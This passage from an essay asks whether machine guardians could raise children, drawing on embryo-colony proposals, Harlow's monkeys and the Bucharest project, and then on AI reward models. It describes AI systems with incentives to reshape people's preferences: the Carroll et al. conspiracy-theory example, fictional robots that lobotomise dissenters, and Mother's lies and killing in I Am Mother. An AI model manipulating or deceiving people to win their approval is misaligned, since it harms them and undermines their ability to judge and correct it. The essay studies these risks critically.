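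A living crew would need an enormous and very fast ship to reach even the nearest stars. *Embryo Space Colonisation to Overcome the Interstellar Time/Distance Bottleneck* (Crowl, Hunt and Hein, 2012) suggests sending frozen embryos, which could travel much more slowly. A solar sail that engineers could build fairly soon might be enough to launch them. After the landing, machines would grow the embryos in artificial wombs and androids would bring up the children. When the interstellar travel blog Centauri Dreams discussed an early version of the idea in 2008, the blog's author knew of no papers on rearing children with robots.

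Crowl and colleagues thought androids could serve as surrogate parents if they had bodies that children could touch and a good command of language. Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, call this perhaps optimistic, although Hein co-wrote the earlier paper with Crowl. They think engineers would first have to understand what other people contribute to a child's development. Some of that contribution may be biological, since infants probably pick up many of their microbes from the people around them, and some is cultural. Deaf children in Nicaragua invented a sign language together in the 1970s, which suggests that children can create some culture on their own. But those children had families who fed and held them, and the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall predicted that a group of infants with no adults would develop pathologically and die out.

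Matthew Edwards, of the University of Toronto, would use the same method on Earth. *Embryo endgames* (2021), a summary of his paper "Android Noahs and Embryo Arks", proposes storing embryos in bunkers or in orbit so that androids could repopulate the planet after a mass extinction. In the first missions, embryos would replace only some of a bunker's adult crew, and the remaining adults would help with the children. Androids would raise children alone only after disasters that outlasted any crew. The plan closely resembles Mother's bunker, except that Edwards's machines do not cause the extinction.

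Szocik (2021), in *Humanity should colonize space in order to survive but not with embryo*, supports the aim of saving the species but rejects this method. According to Edwards's reply, Szocik thinks survival is worth having only if living witnesses link the generations and can tell the story. Without them, the colonists would feel no unity with a humanity that might have been extinct for a million years, and would in effect be a new species. Szocik also holds that people living in space have a right to some assurance about the quality of their lives.

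Edwards answers that people may need to reproduce for one generation without parents present, as oaks and fish do, and could then return to ordinary families. He expects the children to grow up somewhere like a farm, with animals, android guardians that recognise speech and emotion, and groups of "sibling" colonists. Designers would test everything on Earth beforehand. On the new planet, the androids would raise other species first. If some infants did badly, the androids would delay further births until they had found the cause.

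These safeguards are sensible, but they raise a problem that Edwards does not discuss. A proper test on Earth would mean leaving human babies in the sole care of androids before anyone knew whether that was safe, and the results would take about twenty years. Trials with lambs or puppies would reveal little about language or conscience. The rule about delaying births protects later children by applying lessons from what went wrong with earlier ones. Mother learns in much the same way, although Edwards's androids would presumably go on caring for the infants who had done badly.

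Edwards also says that nobody can weigh the sacrifices of the first colonists without considering the generations who might thrive after them. Balistreri (2023), in *Human Extinction, Artificial Womb and Intelligent Machines*, likewise argues that the morality of the project depends on the interests of all possible later generations as well as those of the first children. This reasoning would justify almost any treatment of the first children, provided that the colony lasted. Suppose the first twenty had lives so bad that each cancelled out ten good ones. If the colony then doubled in every generation and everyone else lived well, it would have made up the loss by the fourth generation. The reasoning is the same as in the utilitarian defence of Mother, though here nobody has to die.

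In an article on having children in space, Balistreri and a co-author defend a stricter rule: people should have a child only after making sure they can give it a good life, and a life barely worth living is not enough. By this standard, having children in the early days of a settlement could be irresponsible. The rule especially suits a machine guardian, because the machine has no reason to hurry. A frozen embryo loses nothing by waiting, and Edwards's plan assumes that embryos could wait for thousands of years. But to follow the rule, the guardian would need to know what a child needs from whoever raises it.

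### Cloth mothers

In the 1950s many psychologists assumed that infants become attached to their mothers because mothers feed them. Harry Harlow, of the University of Wisconsin, tested this on rhesus monkeys, and *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) gave the first full account of the results. He took newborns from their mothers within a day of birth and gave each two dummies, one of bare wire and one with a terry-cloth cover. Four infants could get milk only from the cloth dummy and four only from the wire one.

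The infant monkeys fed by a wire dummy and those fed by a cloth dummy drank about the same amount and gained weight at the same rate. Both groups spent far more time clinging to the cloth dummy, and *Affectional responses in the infant monkey* (Harlow and Zimmerman, 1959) reports that this preference lasted throughout the 165 days it covers. The infants fed by the wire dummy went to it for milk and then left. When the experimenters frightened them with a mechanical teddy bear that marched forward beating a drum, the infants overwhelmingly ran to the cloth dummy, whichever dummy had fed them (Harlow, 1959, *Love in Infant Monkeys*).

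The results count against a machine that supplies only food and warmth, and they support DeFalco and Dolezal's complaint about touch in *I Am Mother*. Mother's surfaces are all hard, and DeFalco and Dolezal note that the only thing it has to suit a baby's skin is a glowing blanket. In Carole Stivers's novel *The Mother Code* (2020), engineers give their robots a soft inner hand that unfolds from a hard carbon-composite shell. Padding of this kind would solve the problem if contact were all that mattered.

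Harlow came close to this conclusion. His cloth dummy was available day and night and never lost its temper, and in 1958 he joked that he had built "a very superior monkey mother". He ended his address by suggesting that men were equipped to raise infants, since they could hold a baby as well as women could. But when his monkeys grew up, most could not mate normally, and they behaved strangely around other monkeys. Many of the females who did become mothers ignored or attacked their first infants. The dummy had passed every test Harlow set while the monkeys were young, and some of the harm appeared only in the next generation. A guardian that relied on an exam at sixteen could miss the same kind of harm.

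Harlow and his colleagues went on to study isolation. *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development* defines *total isolation* as being unable to see, hear, smell or touch another monkey. According to a 1965 paper by Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow, most infants recovered after three months of this, although one was so shocked by coming out that it refused to eat and died. Six months left them barely able to play with others, and a year almost wiped out their social behaviour. Infants isolated only after six months in company did less badly. Ethics committees would almost certainly forbid such work now.

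Two later findings are more hopeful. In 1962 Harlow and Margaret Harlow reported that infants with cloth mothers developed almost normally if they could play with other infants for about twenty minutes a day. Ten years later, Harlow and Stephen Suomi brought monkeys who had spent six months in isolation close to normal by pairing them with younger, normally raised females. Other young monkeys seem to have supplied much of what the cloth mother lacked. This is the best evidence for raising children in groups of siblings, as in Edwards's plan. It also suggests that, apart from the lies, Mother's worst decision about Daughter's childhood was to raise her without other children for sixteen years.

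The cloth dummy also did not move or respond to the infant. In 1975 William Mason and Gershon Berkson compared fixed dummies with similar ones that a motor swung about the cage. Nearly all the infant monkeys with a fixed dummy began rocking their bodies, a common sign of isolation, but those with a moving one did not. Some of the damage therefore came from the dummy's stillness, a problem a better machine would not have. But the moving dummy did not respond when an infant cried, so these experiments are weak evidence about an android that would come when called.

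### The Bucharest children

Researchers could not ethically repeat Harlow's monkey experiments on human infants, but Romania's state institutions for abandoned children had already created similar conditions. In April 2001 the Bucharest Early Intervention Project began to compare institutional care with foster care. It recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months (22 on average) from all six of the city's institutions for young children. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, the researchers drew names from a hat to assign 68 children to foster families they had found and trained, and 68 to the usual care. Another 72 children, who had always lived with their own families, served as a comparison.

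According to *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, the institutions had about twelve children to each caregiver. Before the trial, observers judged that all the children in the comparison group, but only about 3 per cent of those in the institutions, had a fully formed attachment to a caregiver. The table gives later results from papers by Charles Nelson and colleagues (2007) and Anna Smyke and colleagues (2010). An attachment is *secure* if the child, after a brief separation from the caregiver in a standard test, seeks comfort from the caregiver and then settles.

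| Measure | Usual care | Foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental score at 42 months (average child = 100) | 77 | 86 | 103 |
| IQ at 54 months | 73 | 81 | 109 |
| Secure attachment at 42 months | 18% | 49% | 65% |

Foster care helped a great deal but did not close the gap, and children placed earlier did better. Those who moved before 18 months scored 94 at 42 months, while those who moved after 30 months scored 80. This may be because the brain needs certain experiences early on. But the children who moved later had also spent longer in an institution, so the trial cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of longer neglect.

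Humphreys and colleagues (2022) found that at 18 the foster-care group still had an average IQ 9 points higher than the usual-care group, and that better caregiving and more secure attachment explained part of the difference. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports a benefit to temperament at 16. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children*, a German study that reviews the Bucharest results, reports that withdrawn behaviour declined when care improved, but indiscriminate friendliness towards strangers declined more slowly.

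If anything, these figures understate how much care matters. The researchers had promised not to keep any child in an institution, and many of the usual-care children later moved to families. By about age 12, the children had spent between 4 and 100 per cent of their lives in institutions, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. Some foster children had also changed homes, as *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* notes.

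The trial compared foster homes with neglectful institutions, so it does not show that a child needs a human family. The homes and institutions differed in many ways, including the number of children, the continuity of care and the attention each child got. A machine guardian with enough bodies could give every child a separate caregiver that never went off shift or changed jobs. It might do better than many parents on continuity and attention, where the institutions were worst.

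A study in St Petersburg helps to show which differences mattered. American and Russian researchers trained the staff of one orphanage to respond warmly to the children, made the groups smaller, and kept the same caregivers with them. A second orphanage got only the training, and a third changed nothing. In the first orphanage, the average developmental score of children without disabilities rose from about 57 to about 92, a much larger gain than in the others. The researchers did not assign the orphanages at random, so other differences between them may have affected the results. But the children were still living in an orphanage, so responsive and consistent care seems to help a great deal even without a family home.

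### A machine that answers

If responsiveness is what counts, do infants care who or what is responding? Experiments on early language give some indication. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had Mandarin speakers play with nine-month-old American babies in twelve short sessions. The babies learned to distinguish two Mandarin sounds that English speakers usually confuse. Other babies, who saw or heard the same speakers only on recordings, did not. This looked like evidence that infants need a person in the room.

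Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2014) taught new verbs to children aged between two and two and a half. The children learned equally well from an adult in the room and from an adult on a live video call, who could respond to them, but did not learn from a recording of someone else's call. The recording lacked *contingency*, meaning that what the adult does depends on what the child has just done. A machine can also respond contingently, and could do so more consistently than a parent who is distracted by other children or a telephone.

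However, a person was still at the other end of the video call, and no experiment of this kind lasts for a whole childhood. DeFalco and Dolezal conclude that there is too little evidence to say whether nanny robots threaten a child's development. They quote the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who expects severe attachment disorders because robots lack the sensitivity and understanding that childcare requires. His objection is weaker now that AI systems are much better at following what people say, but it would still hold if they often missed what infants wanted before the infants could speak.

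A more capable machine might still fail to teach a child to consider other people. Children probably learn this partly by living with others and finding out that a tired or hurt parent wants something too. A guardian that never tired and needed nothing would give a child no practice. Harlow's dummy also needed nothing, and the monkeys who grew up with it made poor mothers. That is only an analogy, since the dummy lacked nearly everything else as well. The concern would still be a reason for a guardian to raise children together, so that each would have to put up with the others.

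### Tutors, toys and companions

Children already spend time with AI systems, though with people around them. The best evidence concerns learning. For *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), a World Bank team including Martín De Simone ran a six-week after-school programme in Benin City, Nigeria, in which secondary pupils practised English with a chatbot while teachers guided them. Pupils randomly chosen for a place scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on the final test than those who missed out, and just over 0.2 higher on the English part. The other pupils got no extra lessons, so part of the gain may have come from the additional time with a teacher.

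Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), gave nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems correctly, but in a later exam without it they did 17 per cent worse than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent and left exam results about the same as without AI. The pupils had apparently used the ordinary chatbot as a crutch. A machine that raised children could avoid this if it noticed when a child could do something only with help.

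Even if a machine tutored very well, that would not show that it could meet a child's need for attachment or friendship. Pupils in both trials had teachers, classmates and families, and the researchers measured test scores. Harlow's monkeys and the Bucharest children lacked something that lessons could not supply, though the Bucharest children's IQs suffered as well. A machine guardian that saw good marks might wrongly conclude that the child was doing well in every other way.

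The evidence on the social side consists mostly of surveys and product tests. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 by the American charity Common Sense Media, found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and about half used one regularly. About a third said that talking to one was at least as satisfying as talking to their real friends, and about a third had taken a serious matter to one instead of to a person. Most still spent more time with their friends. A single survey cannot show whether AI companions cause loneliness or attract teenagers who are already lonely.

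There is even less evidence about younger children. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested talking toys with chatbots inside. A teddy bear called Kumma told the testers where to find knives and matches, and discussed sexual topics at length. Its maker suspended sales. Some toys also acted dismayed when the testers said they had to leave. Makers would want to correct the advice about matches, but the dismay may help to sell toys. In the autumn of 2025, Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, barred people under 18 from open-ended chats after parents sued it.

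These studies don't show how a child would turn out with a machine as the main caregiver, because none of them followed children from infancy or measured the security of attachment as the Bucharest researchers did. They do suggest a fault to look for, which is that the machine might make it hard for the child to leave. A company profits when a child is reluctant to stop talking to its toy. A machine guardian would have no such profit to make, but it would have a similar incentive if it judged itself by how attached the child seemed.

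### The right to an open future

A machine that met all of a child's emotional needs could still wrong her by preparing her for only one kind of life. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg explained why in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). Some rights, such as the right to choose a religion or a career, belong only to people who can make their own decisions. Feinberg argues that children hold these rights "in trust" until they grow up, and that adults can violate them before then. A baby cannot yet walk, but anyone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to walk where she liked.

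Feinberg applies this to schooling. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14, because further schooling threatened the community's way of life. Feinberg thinks two missing years may matter little, but he objects to any education that fits a child for one way of life and shuts her out of the rest. He wants children to reach adulthood with as many opportunities open as possible, so that they can choose among them according to their own talents and wishes.

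He acknowledges that parents also shape the wishes that will guide their child's later choices. He answers that the child takes part early on, because she has a temperament and preferences of her own from the start. Good parents build on these, so she gradually makes more of her own character. This answer is weaker if the guardian picked the embryo and designed every detail of the child's surroundings.

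The philosopher Claudia Mills (2003) objects that nobody can keep every option open. A child who is to become a concert violinist must usually start young and give up other things, and a child who samples everything may never discover what it is like to be devoted to anything. Her objection is sound, and it is a reason not to judge an upbringing by the number of options it leaves. A more modest version of the right to an open future can still be defended. A child should learn that other ways of life exist, hear about them from people who do not despise them, and grow up able to move to one of them.

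An upbringing aimed at one exam could easily fail even this modest test. A guardian that cares only about the score would consider any time the child spends on something the exam leaves out wasted. Mother is less narrow, since Daughter learns ballet and reads philosophers who disagree with each other. But the exam covers thawing embryos and fetal development, and passing it leads to only one occupation, raising the next child. Daughter might have few other options in an empty world whoever raised her, but the world is empty because of Mother. Mother also killed the second child at seven because of one exam score.

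The embryo colonies raise a similar but less wicked problem. Edwards accepts that the colonists would start with whatever values the designers had programmed into the androids. Hein and Baxter ask whether it would be right to imprint infants with, say, religious or libertarian values, and observe that ordinary parents and teachers also pass on their values. The philosopher Edward Regis made a related defence of ships on which generations would live and die before arrival. Centauri Dreams quotes him as arguing that planners would commit people to conditions they had not chosen, but that this happens to everyone born on Earth. The best reply came from a commenter on the blog, who said that most children on Earth have some chance of hearing a dissenting view, while the grandchildren on a ship launched by a sect would have no outsiders to help them challenge their elders.

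An upbringing that left the values out would still shape the children. In James Hogan's novel *Voyage from Yesteryear* (1982), robots raise the first children on a planet of Alpha Centauri, provide whatever they ask for and put nobody in charge. Generations later their descendants still have no hierarchy and treat all goods as free, because it never occurred to anyone to restrict the supply. Hogan likes the result, but the children did not choose it, just as the sect's grandchildren would not have chosen theirs.

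In *Raised by Wolves*, the android Mother teaches children a definite doctrine, that religion is fantasy. Atheists programmed her and another android, Father, and sent them to another planet with twelve embryos. They begin with six, so Campion, the boy at the centre of the story, at first has brothers and sisters, which the monkey experiments suggest is good for a child. By the end of the first episode he is the only one left. When Father tries to contact a ship of believers so that Campion will have human company, Mother attacks him, and later wrecks the ship and brings home some of its children. This is an atrocity, but it gives Campion what Daughter lacks, other children who have learned to see the world differently. He begins to doubt Mother soon afterwards.

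The computers in Keiko Takemiya's manga *Toward the Terra* handle early childhood much better. They control every birth, but they place each baby with human foster parents, who are often loving. On the evidence from Bucharest, this is about the best a machine guardian could do for an infant. At 14 each child takes a maturity test, in which a computer erases most of the child's memories of home and picks out telepaths, whom the system kills. The rest leave their foster parents to train on space stations, and the computers decide what they will become. A student called Shiroe never forgives the computers for taking his parents from him.

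Another student, Keith Anyan, has no such memories to lose. The computers themselves made him to be an ideal leader and kept him in a tank, without parents or playmates, until he was 14. He is the best student at the station.

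## Whether people shaped by a machine can judge it

Shiroe and Keith would probably judge the computers of *Toward the Terra* very differently. To settle whether a guardian acted rightly, its defenders might ask the people it made, as one might ask grown children about their parents, but the guardian influenced every answer. It may have decided that a critic would exist at all, or formed the tastes that lead someone else to approve of it.

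### The complaint of a selected child

Suppose a machine guardian can bring one of two embryos to birth. On a scale where any life above zero is worth living, it expects the first child's life to be worth 80 and the second's 60. It picks the second because she will be easier to manage. When she grows up and complains, the guardian can reply that the other choice would not have given her a better life, because she would never have been born.

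The philosopher Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous as the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It arises from two ideas that most people find plausible. The first, in Parfit's words, is that "what is bad must be bad for someone". The second is that small changes before conception alter who is born, since a different egg or sperm makes a different person. Parfit asked how many people could truly say that they would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. In his main example, a community uses up its natural resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and then much worse. The choice also changes who has children together and when, so the people who suffer later would not have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are still worth living, the choice was bad for none of them, yet it seems clearly wrong.

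The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes six kinds of answer. The most direct is to accept that such choices are not wrong. This has some appeal when parents are choosing, since few people think their own parents should have looked for partners with better genes. It has less appeal when one agent chooses for everybody and picks the children who suit it.

Many consequentialists, like Savulescu, reject the idea that a wrong must have a victim. For them, a world with the first child in it is better by 20 points, which is enough to condemn the choice. But if only the total counts, a hundred billion lives worth 1 point each are better than a billion lives worth 80. Parfit called this kind of result the "repugnant conclusion". A guardian with enough artificial wombs could bring it about, though parents never could. In *Future people, the non-identity problem,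 and person-affecting principles* (2017), Parfit later proposed counting both the total benefit and the size of each person's benefit, so that large gains to individuals could outweigh tiny gains to a vast crowd. On either view, the guardian acted wrongly but did not wrong the second child in particular, so a stranger could make the same complaint with equal authority.

Other philosophers try to save her complaint. Some hold that a choice can wrong a person without making her worse off. For instance, a guardian that owes an open future to everyone it creates wrongs a girl if it creates her intending to deny her one. Others question the assumptions about identity. "The guardian's next child" would have been better off if the guardian had picked the first embryo, much as "the president" becomes taller when a taller candidate wins an election. This explains why the next child seems to get a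 poor deal, but the girl still can't say that *she* would have had a better life.

Another answer is that, before the community in Parfit's example used up its resources, any particular person's chance of being born centuries later was tiny whatever the community did, so it is misleading to say that someone born then owes her life to its choice. This answer does not apply to the selected child, because the guardian took her embryo from a rack and she would certainly not have been born if the guardian had left it there.

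The remaining answer is based on the agent's reasons. Picking a child because she will be easy to manage shows an objectionable attitude towards her, however her life turns out. This seems the best account of what is wrong in the example, but it gives no reason to object to a guardian that chose kindly with a mistaken idea of a good life.

A machine that stores frozen embryos also has a weakness in its defence that parents do not have, because the embryos can wait. If it means to use every embryo eventually, it chooses only when a particular girl is born. She could then make the ordinary complaint that she would have been better off being born later, after it had learned to raise children.

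### A child who already exists

The non-identity problem concerns choices that determine who will exist. Once a girl is alive, her upbringing can make her better or worse off without making her a different person. When Mother kills the second child in *I Am Mother*, a seven-year-old loses perhaps seventy more years of life. The people who died outside the bunker also lost years they might have lived.

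The argument does not justify killing the girl. Mother might say that the girl would never have existed without a project that destroys its failures, so the killing is part of the arrangement that gave her life, and seven good years are better than none. But creating the girl and killing her were separate acts, and Mother could have created her and then spared her. Compared with that, the girl lost nearly everything. A plan made before her birth does not change this, since Mother was free to abandon it. The argument would have some force if a genetic disease had been bound to kill the girl at seven, because then nobody could have given her a longer life, but she died because of a decision about an exam score.

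People raised by a guardian can have good grounds for complaint, but they may not complain, because the guardian also influences what they object to.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain *adaptive preferences*, wants that have adjusted to what a person can get. A woman who has never been allowed to study may sincerely say that she does not want to. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, because the fox does not notice its change of mind.

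*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, gives adaptive preferences as one reason an AI system should not simply do whatever people's behaviour suggests they want. The other reasons are that people want things that harm them and have preferences about how others should behave.

Adapted preferences are not necessarily worthless. Someone who loses a leg and comes to prefer swimming to running has adapted sensibly, and the philosopher Donald Bruckner has defended such preferences. A guardian's case is worse than the swimmer's or the fox's. Nobody took the swimmer's leg or put the grapes out of the fox's reach to change what they wanted, but a guardian that wanted contented people could choose the limits they grew up under and then cite their contentment as proof that the limits were right.

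### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a formal model of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores what happens. The agent looks for the *policy*, or way of choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward.

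In a *dynamic-reward* decision process, the person doing the scoring can change too. The process is

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

where S is the set of world states and A the set of actions. Θ is the set of states of mind the person might be in, including preferences, beliefs and moods. T gives the probability of the next world state *and* the next state of mind after each action, and each state of mind θ has its own reward function R_θ. One event can therefore get different scores from different versions of the same person. The scores are the ones a good method of learning preferences would extract from the person at the time. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone has a single true reward function, or that researchers could find it if it existed.

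The main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. The ordinary Bob scores being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at 10. The converted Bob scores them at 100 and −100. Each Bob also applies his scores to times when he would be the other one, so the ordinary Bob objects to showing conspiracy theories even to a future self who would enjoy them.

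Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment. The first conspiracy theory scores -100, because the ordinary Bob is still the judge. After that the converted Bob is the judge, and each further theory scores 100.

- After one step, influencing him has earned −100 and doing nothing 10.
- After two steps, the totals are 0 and 20.
- After three steps, they are 100 and 30.
- After ten steps, they are 800 and 100.

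From the third step on, converting Bob scores higher on the system's objective than leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy makes the person's evaluations develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The system in the example has this incentive if it plans far enough ahead, even if it has no wish to harm or convert Bob.

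The same numbers can describe a childhood. A girl of three wants to see the world outside her bunker. Each year, her guardian can either teach her to love the bunker or leave the subject alone. The lessons upset her in the first year, but after that she enjoys them and is proud of her home. If each year is scored by her approval at the time, thirteen years of lessons total 1,100 points, and leaving the subject alone totals 130. A guardian that cared only about that total would give the lessons. At sixteen she would sincerely endorse them and score a childhood without them at −1,300, the same score she would have given at three to the childhood she had.

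Planning less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of these processes, where the change is permanent and raises the long-run average score, a system that plans far enough ahead always scores higher by influencing people. But a system that looks only one step ahead may fill a person's feed with clickbait because it does not account for the loss of trust. A guardian that raises children has to plan over decades anyway.

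Defenders of adding up momentary scores may object to the example's numbers, arguing that if conversion were really so bad, the ordinary Bob should have scored it at −10,000. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to compensate, and the two could go on doing this forever. They also question whether scores given in different states of mind belong on one scale.

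A second example has the same numbers but a different story. Diana is lying tired on her sofa, looking at her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes until she starts and then wants to do more. Many people would favour nudging her, although her case is mathematically identical to Bob's. Only knowing what the influence was for and how it worked could distinguish the two cases. Similarly, a child who hates learning to read for a year and loves books ever after may have the same scores as the girl in the bunker. A grown child's approval therefore cannot by itself show which kind of upbringing she had.

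### Eight ways of counting

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI system that can change the person it serves. Under each objective, a different version of the person has the authority to judge the system.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to please |
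| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so converting Bob pays at once |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early views, or push someone into a life they come to hate |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to develop better than they would have alone, and can still cause harmful influence |
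| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how these develop | Blocks good influence along with bad |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Misses long-term harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those of one state of mind that someone has declared correct | Somebody must decide which one is correct |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | Those of every state of mind the person could reach | Often permits nothing except inaction |

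The fault in the initial-reward objective is the least obvious. In a variation on one of Parfit's cases, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, though the life would make him miserable. An assistant that served his first ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep him one, even as he gave every later step a reward of −10. A guardian faces a further difficulty, because a newborn has no opinions about most of what will happen to her.

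*Unambiguous desirability* is the most cautious idea in the table. A policy passes if every state of mind the person could reach rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system then picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some states of mind without making it worse for others. Suppose it has ten steps with Bob and shows him conspiracy theories in *k* of them. The ordinary Bob's score is

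10 × (10 − k) − 100k = 100 − 110k

Doing nothing scores 100, so the ordinary Bob rejects any *k* above zero. The converted Bob would welcome all ten nudges, but the test requires both to agree. In effect, every version of the person has a veto, including versions the person never becomes. Diana would get no nudges either.

A powerful guardian would make this worse. The more kinds of person it could turn a child into, the more vetoes there would be. If it could produce almost any mind, nearly everything it did would draw an objection from some possible mind. "Doing nothing" is also a poor baseline for raising a baby, because the baby would die. The comparison would have to be with another carer, such as a foster family, and somebody would have to choose which.

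Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either be so cautious that their systems do very little, or make contestable judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other through changes of mind without a theory of how to do so.

### Making someone who approves

A guardian that creates a person instead of changing one avoids losing points in the first step. If it can choose or edit an embryo so that the girl will love the bunker from the start, it earns 1,300 points over thirteen years instead of 1,100. The incentive to produce approval is stronger than it was with Bob, and there is no earlier self to object. The approving creatures at the end of *AI 2027* are an extreme case.

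Several of the eight objectives then cannot be applied to the girl, because she has no evaluations from before she existed and no natural development that would have taken place without the guardian. Real-time and final reward can still be applied, and both favour making enthusiasts. Privileged reward can also be applied, because Carroll and colleagues allow the favoured state of mind to be one that the person never reaches. Using it would mean judging the girl's life by a standard that does not depend on what she thinks, and the dispute would then be about who chose that standard.

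Converting Bob is morally different from creating an enthusiast because, as Carlsmith would point out, only the conversion overrides what someone already wanted. But the enthusiast's approval is still evidence only that the guardian can make enthusiasts, not that her life is good, since she would have loved a bad life just as much.

The complaint returns when the guardian shapes a whole society. Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could describe the combined preferences of a group. In a group of a hundred people, sixty might approve of the guardian. If only those sixty may have children, and the children take after them, approval could reach 100 per cent in the next generation without anybody changing their mind. Like the ordinary Bob, the forty who objected existed before the change and opposed it, so the guardian cannot answer them by appealing to the non-identity problem.

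### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) gives an extreme example of converting dissenters. Underhill sells simple household robots in a small town. A rival shop opens with machines called humanoids, whose Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". The humanoids work for free, and they soon replace the police and bank tellers and drive Underhill out of business. They forbid anything that might be dangerous, including suicide, and they make people who resist happy by operating on their brains.

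Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, is the inventor of the humanoids. His scientific discovery had led to a war that destroyed his planet, and he designed the machines to protect people and to be beyond the control of anyone who might misuse them. He and Underhill try to destroy the machines' central base from a distance and fail. The humanoids take Sledge away for surgery, and he comes back cheerful, with no memory of who he was. They tell him, according to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, that a brain tumour had made him imagine he was their creator. Underhill then assures the machine beside him that he is perfectly happy too, because he does not want the operation.

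The humanoids can therefore collect two kinds of approval, and neither is useful for judging them. Underhill's is a lie, which a machine that could read minds would detect, while Sledge's is sincere. If the humanoids had to maximise the approval people express at the end, operating on Sledge would be the right choice. It would soon also be the better choice if approval were added up over time. Respecting what Sledge wanted at the start would have meant leaving him alone.

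Readers see through Sledge's contentment because they, like Underhill, met him before the surgery. A child whom the humanoids had made equally content from birth would talk the same way, but nobody could compare her with an earlier self.

### Proposals to limit the shaping

Since 2024 other researchers have tried to say which kinds of influence an AI system should be allowed to have. Kanwal and Tran give the fullest answer in *Constructive Alignment* (2026). They argue that preferences have layers, from passing urges to lasting values, and that people form them by interacting with the world, so no system could avoid influencing those preferences. They would let a system try to improve a person's well-being only within five limits.

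*Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers, such as working so hard to support a family that one never sees it. *Reflective endorsement* requires that the person not much regret how things went, judging by the preferences she has at the end. *Bounded influence* caps the gap between the person's preferences and those she would have had under some baseline policy, both at any one time and added up over the whole period. *Epistemic integrity* forbids making her factual beliefs less accurate where her preferences depend on them. *Empowerment under uncertainty* requires the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

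The table applies these to Sledge, and to a girl whom a guardian has taught from birth to love her bunker.

| Limit | Sledge after surgery | The girl in the bunker |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Passes, since he has no conflicts left | Passes |
| Reflective endorsement | Passes | Passes |
| Bounded influence | Fails, compared with the man he would have been | Depends on the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Fails, since he has forgotten who built the machines | Fails if the guardian lied to her, but may pass if it only left things out |
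| Empowerment under uncertainty | May not apply, if the machines are sure what he wants | May not apply, because the guardian formed her wants and knows them well |

Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because it relies on the person's judgment after the influence has taken effect. Aiming for coherence could even push a guardian in the wrong direction, since the easiest way to end a conflict between someone's values is to remove one of them.

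Bounded influence does more to protect people, but it needs a baseline, and Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that choosing one is a moral decision. They suggest that the baseline for a pupil might be a human tutor. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences come from discrimination or addiction. If a guardian raised every child, there would be no children brought up differently to compare with its own. If it used its usual methods as the baseline, the comparison would show no influence on the girl in the bunker.

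The rule about beliefs is the one Mother plainly breaks with the invented plague. The rule covers facts but not moral views, and a guardian can still shape a child a great deal by choosing which true things to tell her. Someone also has to measure the errors, and if the guardian does it, the rule protects the child only from lies the guardian admits to itself.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study almost the opposite danger, that an assistant might keep people as they were. In their model each person's values slowly follow a changing world, while an assistant builds up a picture of those values and pulls the person towards it. The picture is always a little out of date. With steady change, the person ends up behind the world by

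lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

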